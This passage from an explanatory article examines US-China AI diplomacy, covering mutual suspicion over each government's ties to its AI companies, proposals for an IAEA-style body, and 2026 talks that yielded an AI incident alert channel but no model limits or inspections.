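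Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI if limits on the technology itself can't be checked. A ban on AI attacks against hospitals, for instance, would not require inspecting anyone's models. But other states would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

### How each capital reads the other's companies

Any agreement would have to overcome mutual suspicion. According to the Cairo Review, the US and Chinese governments each treat the other's growing influence over its AI companies as evidence of a weapons programme. Chinese analysts cite the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and reports that the company's engineers work inside the National Security Agency (NSA). They conclude that the US government will not let a company's principles constrain it once AI matters enough. A former head of the NSA sits on OpenAI's board, and American executives have compared advanced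 AI to nuclear weapons. Someone in Beijing who already assumes that the companies and the government work together could interpret such comparisons as official policy.

Many American analysts regard China's AI developers as effectively nationalised. The Cairo Review finds no sign that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work and notes that American ones openly are, though secrecy in China may explain part of the difference.

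Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which is evidence that an American company can resist its government. But a Chinese official planning for a crisis would be wise to give more weight to the punishment that followed.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison because people use his chips for video games and medical imaging. He wants to sell more of them to China, but he has a point that such language invites rivals to expect the worst. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an American-led body, modelled on the IAEA, that could include China. The Cairo Review supports the idea, arguing that Beijing will see American safety rules as containment unless it helps write them. Vaynman and Volpe's objection to such a body applies mainly to inspections, so the body could still pass on warnings and compare safety tests.

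### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have started by discussing an alert system for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

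President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, instead of "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

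In November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a new agreement on safety. But according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. "Minimum guardrails" could mean a shared principle or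 a firm limit, and Trump's remarks make a firm limit unlikely. The United States had also tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over chips as unresolved.

By early December, the talks had therefore produced a dialogue and a promised alert channel, but no known limit on any model and no inspections. This roughly matched the Cairo Review's prediction that the dialogue would be more useful for managing crises than for controlling arms. An alert channel suits a technology in the dead zone because neither side has to open its laboratories, but it depends entirely on each side being willing to report its own failures.

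Two days before the summit, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Ownership affects how soon officials learn of an accident. Bessent can't warn Beijing about an accident at an American company until someone tells him, and California's reporting law allows developers 15 days. Officials who ran their own AI laboratory would probably hear within hours, but they might not share what they knew. Soviet officials knew very quickly what had happened at Sverdlovsk, yet they publicly blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat.
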